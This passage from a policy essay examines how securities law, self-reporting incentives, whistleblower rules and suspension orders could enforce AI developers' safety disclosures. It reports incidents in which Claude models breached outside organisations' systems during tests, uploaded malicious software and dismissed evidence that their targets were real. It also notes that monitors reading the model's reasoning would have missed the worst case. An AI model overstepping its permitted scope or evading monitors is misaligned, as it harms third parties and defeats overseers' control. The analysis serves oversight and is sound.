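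Congress gave companies further protection in 1995 with a "safe harbour" for forecasts. Investors cannot win damages over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings, or if the investors fail to prove that the company knew it was false. This is sensible for sales forecasts, since companies would otherwise stop making them. The safe harbour also covers many statements about AI safety, such as a prediction that a planned safeguard will work. It doesn't apply to a company's first public share sale or to cases the SEC brings.

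The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company, tested how these rules apply to technical claims. In December 2020, the company discovered that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in its updates. In 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, alleging that a "Security Statement" on the company's website described strong passwords and tight access controls while employees were writing to each other that both were poor.

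In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about SolarWinds's risk factors and its first report of the attack. He allowed the fraud claims about the Security Statement to continue. The company had written that page mainly for customers, but investors could read it too. By the same reasoning, investors could sue over a safety framework that an AI developer publishes on its website. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. SolarWinds could have avoided the surviving claims by not publishing a Security Statement, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

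The SEC is also bringing fewer cases. Cornerstone Research and New York University counted 56 new actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries in the year to September 2025, 30% fewer than the year before. Nearly all 56 predated the change of leadership in January 2025. Paul Atkins, who became chair that April, has said the agency should concentrate on genuine fraud, so the drop may partly reflect the agency choosing better cases. Investors can still sue without the SEC, but that may become harder too. In September 2025 the agency announced that it would let companies go public even if they require investors to use private arbitration instead of class actions.

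### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, began the first public share sale in the United States by a company whose main business is frontier AI models. It devotes 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that these pages include a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

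That warning is unusual in a prospectus, but it applies to every frontier developer and gives no information about Anthropic's own models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and is mostly repetitive boilerplate.

The first amendment, on 2 November, was more informative. It added that Anthropic "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The policy, which the company calls a "voluntary framework", sets this threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Three days after the amendment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed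 an early warning threshold for automated research.

On 10 November Anthropic filed a second amendment stating that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had published a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

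Section 11 gave Anthropic a strong reason to make the change before it sold any shares. If the company had decided that it had met the threshold but left "may imminently meet" in the document, it would have been presenting a past event as a possibility, much as Google's parent did. The 22 banks selling the shares would also have been exposed to liability. METR's review or the company's own safety process could also explain the timing, and nothing public shows which mattered most. But the company moved from a vague warning to a specific and somewhat awkward admission within eight days, which is what a strict liability rule should produce.

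SB 53 might not have produced the same admission. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with California's law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further. California may therefore be unable to enforce the policy's thresholds as promises under SB 53's compliance clause. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, and it issued three new versions between late April and early July 2026. Securities law doesn't prevent these revisions, but it makes the company liable if it misleads investors about whether it has crossed a threshold it set.

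This pressure will ease now that the sale is over. Anthropic can rely on the safe harbour for later forecasts, and investors will face the *Macquarie* rule if they sue over later omissions. Anthropic's executives will have to certify its regular reports, which they did not have to do for the registration statement. But the section 906 certification covers the company's finances, and a dangerous test result may have little to do with those.

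Section 11 damages also exclude any amount an investor paid above the offer price. Anthropic's shares were offered at $83 and opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). If it emerged that the filing had omitted something serious and the price fell to $90, an investor who bought at the opening price would have lost $21.50 a share but could recover nothing under Section 11, because the shares would still be worth more than the offer price. If the price fell to $60, the same investor could recover at most $23 of a $51.50 loss.

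### False claims about AI

The SEC has punished companies for false statements about AI, though the best-known cases involve firms that exaggerated what their technology could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its AI system for taking drive-through orders, most of which still needed human help. Presto paid no penalty, partly because of its poor finances.

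Rule 10b-5 also protects investors in private companies. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were allegedly completing them by hand.

These cases are easier than a case over a hidden danger would be. The investors had paid for technology that didn't exist, and the SEC could prove it by counting how often a human stepped in. But when a developer conceals a dangerous ability, its model can do more than the developer admits, and investors may see that as good news.

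### Harm to people who own no shares

Securities law judges a fact's importance by whether a reasonable investor would care about it, and harm by what investors lost. Neither measure reliably shows how much danger a company has hidden from the public.

Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Suppose a company of that size hid a flaw in its model, and the flaw led to a cyberattack that cost hospitals and their patients $5 billion. If the company paid $100 million of this, the direct cost would be 0.005% of its value. Even if it paid the full $5 billion, the cost would be 0.25%, and shares often move by more than that in a day for no obvious reason. Investors would struggle to prove that the concealment had cost them anything, and the hospitals could not sue under Rule 10b-5 unless they had bought or sold the shares.

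The reputational losses that were so large in the accounting cases also depend on who was harmed. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, with no sign of a further loss of reputation. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found that British financial firms lost almost nine times the amount of the fine in market value when they had wronged customers or investors, but that their shares did not fall, and if anything rose slightly, when they had harmed other people.

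Most people a frontier model could harm are not its customers, so a developer that hides a danger to them may lose little more than the fine. Legislators therefore cannot count on the market to bring the developer's total loss to seven times a small penalty when it conceals this kind of danger.

Bad news for the public may sometimes be good news for shareholders. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as using AI to speed up its own research, so an investor might welcome the news that the company had crossed the threshold. Its shares opened 34% above the offer price nine days after that announcement. Many other factors affected the price, but the disclosure clearly did not deter buyers. If a company had concealed the same fact, its shares might have risen when the truth came out, and most shareholders would have had no loss to sue over.

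Anthropic's legal form only partly addresses this. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, not the other people whose interests the directors must consider.

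## Finding breaches and rewarding self-reporting

Neither investors nor an Attorney General can sue over a dangerous test result they have never heard of. Many kinds of wrongdoing leave evidence outside the company. Polluted water flows downstream, and false accounts eventually fail to match the bank balance. But an AI developer keeps its test results, logs and internal messages on its own computers, so a hidden result may leave no trace elsewhere until someone is hurt.

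Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light. They compared other companies with former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed in 2002, because those clients' new auditors had good reason to look hard for old problems. Nobody has a similar estimate for AI, but the chance of discovering an unreported incident is presumably lower because outsiders have less evidence to examine.

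### Four incidents in Anthropic's logs

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases, as McKerchar recounted in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

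Those three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. An inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, each of which contained at least ten hours of a model's work.

Anthropic searched its transcripts after a rival's disclosure, but it skipped some and missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. It discovered the omission in August, about seven months after the incident, while assembling records to share with METR, the outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

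Better monitoring would help, but it can fail in the most serious cases. Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company also wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. Anthropic said its first account was partly the result of wanting to disclose quickly. A law that treated every such correction as proof of an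 earlier false statement would encourage companies to report later and say less.

### How a penalty can discourage testing

A heavy fine for hiding bad results can make a company less willing to look for them. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and gives the company information worth $3 million. The company runs the test. Now suppose the test has a 10% chance of producing a result that would cost $50 million in lost sales if published, and the fine for hiding it is large enough that the company would certainly publish. The expected cost of testing rises to $6 million, so the company does better by not testing.

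In a 2012 paper on dangerous products, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that mandatory disclosure tells consumers more of what a company already knows, but that the company may learn more under voluntary disclosure because it can keep bad news to itself. Jennifer Arlen had similarly argued in 1994 that when companies are liable for their employees' crimes, a higher penalty may lead them to monitor less if their own monitoring supplies the evidence against them.

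SB 53 partly limits this, because a large developer that promises a test in its framework must run it. But the developer can promise fewer tests next year. Its staff can also discuss a worrying result by phone and leave it out of the written assessment, which would be very hard for an outsider to detect.

### A lower fine for those who confess

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to Becker's model. A company that stays silent about a breach faces a fine *F* with probability *p*, so its expected penalty is *pF*. If the authority fines anyone who confesses slightly less than *pF*, a company that cares only about money will confess. Breaking the law still costs almost *pF*, so the discount hardly weakens deterrence.

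Suppose ten companies each commit a breach that carries a $10 million fine, and the authority catches one in five. Without a discount, it finds two breaches and collects $20 million. If it offers a $1.9 million fine to companies that confess, all ten confess, because the expected fine for staying silent is $2 million. The authority then collects $19 million and learns about all ten breaches. It also saves the cost of proving those cases and can focus its investigators on companies that have not reported. The companies face a certain fine instead of a risky one, which Kaplow and Shavell count as a second benefit.

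An 81% discount is less lenient than it looks, because a company that stays silent has a four-in-five chance of escaping the penalty anyway. The authority must keep its investigators even if every company now confesses. Without them, the one-in-five chance of being caught, *p*, would fall and companies would stop reporting themselves.

The scheme also becomes much weaker when discovery is unlikely or when a report leads to lawsuits. In the table, the fine is still $10 million, and any lawsuits are assumed to cost the company $30 million once the breach is public.

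| Situation | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting, before any fine | Fine at which the company still reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of discovery, no lawsuits | $2 million | $0 | Just under $2 million |
| 1% chance of discovery, no lawsuits | $100,000 | $0 | Just under $100,000 |
| 20% chance of discovery, lawsuits | $8 million | $30 million | None |
| 80% chance of discovery, lawsuits | $32 million | $30 million | Just under $2 million |
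| 20% chance of discovery, confidential report that cuts lawsuits to $3 million | $8 million | $3 million | Just under $5 million |

If a company has a 1% chance of being caught, it will report its own breach only if the fine for self-reporting is so small that it deters almost nothing. Lawyers might also charge more than $100,000 to prepare the report. If reporting leads to lawsuits, even waiving the entire fine may not persuade the company to come forward. The authority then has to raise the chance of discovery or keep the report confidential.

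California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. But the law does not reduce penalties for developers that report their own breaches. If an incident happened because a developer ignored its own framework, reporting it could expose the developer to a fine of up to $1 million for that breach. Hiding it risks the same fine plus up to $1 million more for failing to report. If each fine were imposed at its maximum, hiding the incident would have a lower expected cost when the chance of discovery was below 50%.

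### Confessions to the EPA

Since 1996, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through its own audits or compliance system can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine. If it found the violation some other way, that part is cut by 75%. The company must report within 21 days of discovery, and before a regulator or plaintiff would probably have found the problem. It must usually fix the problem within 60 days. The EPA can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the law. Repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm don't qualify.

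The policy has a mixed record. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies disclosed under it with those the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more of them concerned paperwork rather than pollution. Companies may have been willing to report a missing form but not an illegal discharge.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. That fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which a discount for self-reporting works only alongside a real threat of enforcement. In a later study, Short and Toffel found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, even though regulators shifted their attention elsewhere. Companies that volunteer may just be better run,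 so the improvement doesn't prove that a discount would change how a reluctant company behaves.

An earlier EPA programme is a closer match for AI transparency duties. Chemical companies must tell the agency when they learn that a substance may pose a substantial risk to health or the environment. In 1991 the EPA invited them to search their files for studies they should have submitted, and offered to fine them a fixed amount per study, up to $1 million per company. The companies handed over more than 10,000 studies, so the agency had evidently known very little about how much was missing.

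DuPont still failed to report what it knew about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, including evidence that the chemical passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. The EPA learned of this after a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of a West Virginia farmer obtained the company's documents and sent them to the agency. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The $1 million limit on penalties had not been enough to get DuPont to disclose its most damaging information, which it could expect to lead to very expensive lawsuits.

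### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crews at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the scheme the following year. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The scheme has received around two million reports.

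Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. A 2001 law gave pilots and air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for most incidents they reported, but made it an offence not to report. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before and 980 in the first year of the new system, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. More dangerous flying obviously can't explain a 65-fold rise. Denmark introduced the protection and the duty together, so the figures can't show which mattered more.

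A pilot who reports a near miss was often in the aircraft and wants the danger fixed, but an AI developer may profit from the practice that caused the incident. Confidentiality should therefore do more to encourage reports of near misses and honest errors than reports of a decision to release a model despite a bad test.

### Inspectors and outside evaluators

SB 53 does not provide California with inspectors who can visit developers' offices and read their logs. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risk while government checks their claims, and concludes that the state needs a stronger evaluation system to do the checking. The EU's AI Office has more formal power, since it can demand documents and access to a model, and fine a developer that refuses. But inspectors with access still need to know where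 to look, as Anthropic's search showed.

An evaluator that runs its own test has the advantage of holding the records. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise and found that the model had acted outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Because the institute had the records, Anthropic could not have kept the incident quiet. The institute published its finding on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. However, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access during the test, so outside testing can also create incidents.

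METR has approached the problem from inside companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Examples that readers of the public version could not see led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

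In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company wants outsiders to read it and publish their conclusions. It also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

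METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It was METR's first report under terms that allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information. METR could still disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details could speed up its competitors.

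Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic stated in its public report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording may have been accurate, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, the public learned how close the figure was to two only because an outsider had read both versions.

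The redactions have a reasonable purpose because, as in Ding's model, publishing the details might help rivals move faster, which could increase the danger. But a company can also use redactions to hide embarrassing evidence, and readers cannot tell the difference. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The same rule should apply to evaluators' reports, but the evaluator should also send the unredacted version to the state in confidence, so that an official can check whether a redaction protects a secret or hides a breach.

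METR's access also depends on Anthropic's consent. A developer that expects a bad review can decline to invite an evaluator, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's work so far shows little sign of such softening. After its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated assessment and expected the company to revise the public report. But a law that relies on evaluators should give them access by right and let someone other than the developer choose them. Illinois's compulsory audits will give auditors access by right, but developers there will still hire their own auditors.

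### Employees and what a tip is worth

An employee may already know about a breach that an inspector would need months to find. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Where they could identify who exposed the alleged fraud, inside or outside the company, it was employees in 17% of cases and the SEC in 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

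Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too.

Congress created a similar reward for securities cases in 2010. A whistleblower who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to a successful case receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected if the sanctions exceed $1 million. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including one award of almost $279 million. In the year to September 2024 it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Rewards attract a lot of worthless tips, and the agency has to employ people to sort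 them.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not pay them. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. An employee who sues needs to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

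A "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a false report would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations to a government agency.

Adding the SEC's whistleblower awards to SB 53 would achieve little at current fine levels. The SEC pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million, so a whistleblower whose tip led to a single maximum fine of $1 million would get nothing. Without that threshold, the highest award would be 30% of the fine, or $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI researcher's annual pay. If the EU paid the SEC's 10% to 30% on a $600 million fine, a whistleblower could receive between $60 million and $180 million. To offer a meaningful reward, California would need larger fines or fixed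 awards.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the firings were about safety or speaking out.

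The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged others at the company from speaking openly about safety.

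No public evidence settles which account is right, or shows that the three revealed a breach of any law. But evaluators learn a lot by talking to staff. If employees believe they could be fired for saying the wrong thing to METR, they will say less, even if OpenAI had good reasons for these dismissals.

SB 53 would be of limited help in a dispute like this because its list of protected recipients doesn't include outside evaluators. Adding them would be simple, and a company could still protect secrets unrelated to safety if it set out the limits in writing before the evaluator arrived. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its four incidents gives employees permission to share confidential information, which leaves much less to dispute afterwards.

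### Setting the penalties

In the earlier example of a safety test, publishing a bad result costs the company $50 million. If a hidden result has a 10% chance of being discovered, the fine must exceed $500 million to deter concealment, ignoring the sales the company would also lose if the result came out. An evaluator who raised that chance to 50% would reduce the necessary fine to $100 million.

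The fine for failing to test can be much smaller. Testing has an expected cost of $6 million and gives the company knowledge worth $3 million, so it leaves the company $3 million worse off on average. If the law names the required tests, a missing one should be easy to notice. With a 90% chance of discovery, a fine of about $3.4 million is enough.

Fining companies for the bad result itself makes both problems worse. If the state fines a company $10 million whenever it reports a dangerous capability, reporting costs $60 million instead of $50 million, and the fine needed to deter concealment rises by $100 million. Testing also becomes less attractive, because the company now has a 10% chance of owing another $10 million.

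The law should therefore punish concealment most heavily, set a penalty for skipping a required test that is large enough to make testing worthwhile, and impose little or no penalty for a bad result that the company reports promptly. Denmark's aviation law works in much the same way. Controllers who report a mistake are usually safe from punishment, but hiding one is an offence. SB 53 instead sets a single maximum penalty of $1 million, which in this example is too low to deter concealment or even to deter a company from skipping a test it had promised to run.

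Leniency needs limits, or a company could report a serious flaw and carry on without fixing it. The EPA's exclusions for repeated violations and serious harm, and its deadline for fixing the problem, are a good starting point. A developer should also lose the discount if it reports itself only after an evaluator or employee has alerted the state.

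## Suspending use until the duty is met

A developer with enough revenue can pay a fine and still withhold the required information. A suspension order stops the use, sale or deployment of an AI system until the developer meets its duty. The cost grows each day the suspension lasts and is higher for a large business than for a small one.

A suspension also gives a company that appeals a reason to want a quick ruling, because it loses sales until the case is decided, unless a judge lifts the order early. Companies that appealed against GDPR fines in Ireland, by contrast, kept the money for years while the courts considered their cases.

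### Ten days without one model

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is about $185 million a day. Suppose one model earns a quarter of this and, when the state suspends it, half of its revenue moves to the company's other models. The table compares Anthropic's loss with that of a company at California's $500 million threshold, under the same assumptions.

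| | Revenue of $500 million a year | Revenue of $17 billion a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Daily revenue from all models | $1.4 million | $185 million |
| Daily revenue from the suspended model | $340,000 | $46 million |
| Daily loss after half the spending moves | $170,000 | $23 million |
| Loss over ten days | $1.7 million | $231 million |
| California's maximum fine for one violation | $1 million | $1 million |

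The larger company would lose $1 million in about an hour, and the smaller one in about six days. Lost revenue overstates the damage, because a model nobody is using needs no computing power. But the calculation leaves out customers who switch to a rival and never return.

If the problem is a missing framework or model report, the company can avoid nearly all of this loss by publishing the document on the first day. For the same reason, suspension is a poor deterrent to hiding an incident. Once the authorities found out, the company could file its report the next day and lose only $23 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost is $2.3 million, far less than the $17 million that a company gained by hiding an incident in the earlier example. To outweigh that gain, the suspension would have to last at least eight days even if the company reported at once, or come with a large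 fine.

### The Cruise robotaxi case

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, lost its permits partly over what it told regulators about a crash. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

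Cruise left the dragging out of its account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. On a video call with NHTSA the morning after the crash, Cruise employees summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon the company filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it didn't correct the report, and its follow-up report ten days after the crash didn't mention the dragging either.

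California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had at first shown it only part of the video, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the DMV indefinitely suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

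The fines came much later:

| Date | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Indefinite suspension of driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement |

The state fine could have reached $1.5 million, and Cruise had offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). The federal fine of $1.5 million was for incomplete reports to NHTSA, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation. The agreement also required Cruise to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year, and prosecutors could revive the charge if it failed to do so.

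Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped all its driverless operations in the United States. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. A year later General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business. By comparison, the three fines totaled $2.1 million.

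The suspension does not deserve credit for all of this. The timing suggests that it caused the immediate halt, because Cruise kept its driverless cars on California's roads for three weeks after the crash and stopped only when the state ordered it to. But the DMV also considered the cars unsafe, so it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

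A crash can do comparable damage to a company that conceals nothing. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber stopped testing in every city, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there, and the company sold its self-driving division in 2020. Bad publicity also hurt Cruise, and it got much worse when news broke that the company had withheld information.

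Money also played a large part in the closure. Cruise was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter, so the lost fares hardly mattered. The suspension delayed Cruise while its rival Waymo continued to expand, and when General Motors gave up, it cited the cost of building the business and growing competition. Frontier developers may be in a similar position. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the same quarter that it took in $17 billion, so investors' confidence that it could resume sales would probably matter more than ten days of revenue.

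### Companies that left the market

Some companies respond to the threat of exclusion by leaving. The OTC Bulletin Board was an American system for quoting prices of shares not listed on a major exchange. Until 1999, companies could appear on it without filing reports with the SEC. A new rule, phased in over about a year, removed those that didn't file.

Bushee and Leuz found in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* that about 76% of the companies that had not been reporting, more than 2,600 in all, then left the Bulletin Board, and only about a quarter complied. The companies that left were mostly small, and for many of them, preparing reports apparently cost more than staying was worth.

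Most companies that did not report to the SEC moved to the Pink Sheets, where reporting was not required, but their shares became harder to trade. Shares in companies that began to report became easier to trade. Shares in companies that had been reporting all along also became easier to trade and rose in price, perhaps because investors no longer suspected every company on the Bulletin Board of hiding something.

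A later study, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Twilight Zone* (2017), found the same pattern across markets. Shares were harder to trade and more prone to crashes on the Pink Sheets than on the Bulletin Board, and even more so on the "Grey Market", where disclosure rules were weakest. Two decades after the first rule, the SEC closed much of the gap by amending Rule 15c2-11 so that brokers can publicly quote a company's shares only if the company publishes current information (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *When Disclosure Pays*).

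The Bulletin Board rule gave investors new information about a quarter of the companies it targeted, while the rest kept trading somewhere less visible. A frontier developer could not replace its customers in California or the EU so easily. It might still withhold one product from a market, as Meta did in 2024 with a version of its Llama model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. That would be a partial failure for a duty meant to inform the public, because the model would remain in use elsewhere and nobody would have learned more about it.

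### "No data, no market"

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, applies the same idea to a whole industry. Since 2007 it has barred companies from making or importing a tonne or more of most chemicals a year unless they register them with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. Without registration, they cannot lawfully sell those chemicals either, a principle the regulation calls "no data, no market". Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances.

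In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that about a third of the files it had examined for the most heavily used chemicals did not meet the data requirements. The agency's own checks that year found important information missing in nearly three-quarters of cases, but it had chosen files that looked likely to have gaps.

The rule worked best at registration. For years, software did the first check, which detected empty fields but didn't assess the quality of the answers. Once a company had its registration number, it could usually keep selling while the agency asked for the missing studies, so the threat of exclusion became much weaker. The agency added manual checks in 2016, and in 2019 it agreed with the Commission to raise the minimum share of files examined in depth from 5% to 20%.

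An AI law that blocked a model's release until its developer filed a report would probably have the same weakness. Nearly every developer would file a report, but some would include as little as they could. Specifying the report's contents would help, but the authority would also need the power to suspend a model later if the report turned out to be false.

### What the European Commission can order

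The AI Act lets the Commission remove a general-purpose model from the European market. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes its powers as a sequence that escalates:

1. The Commission asks the provider for documents. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, the request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and the AI Office may talk to the provider first.
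2. If the documents are not enough, the Commission tests the model itself or appoints independent experts to do it.
3. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue". If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter.
4. The Commission requests a measure. It can ask the provider to comply with certain duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also reaches people who already have the product.
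5. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* uses the word "request", so an ordinary withdrawal ultimately depends on the threat of a fine. The Commission's power under the article to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, but not Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55, and its power to restrict a model is not tied to any one duty. But a developer that had hidden an incident could dispute whether the Commission may keep its model off the market until it reports the incident.

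Since August, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has allowed the European Commission to act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission need only find that the provider appears, at first sight, to have broken the Act, but the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A late model report would rarely meet that test, though evidence that a company had hidden a model's escape from its control might.

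The same regulation strengthens the second step. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that it cannot watch the evaluation. It is less certain that the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 staff supervising these models by 2030.

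### The withdrawal of June 2026

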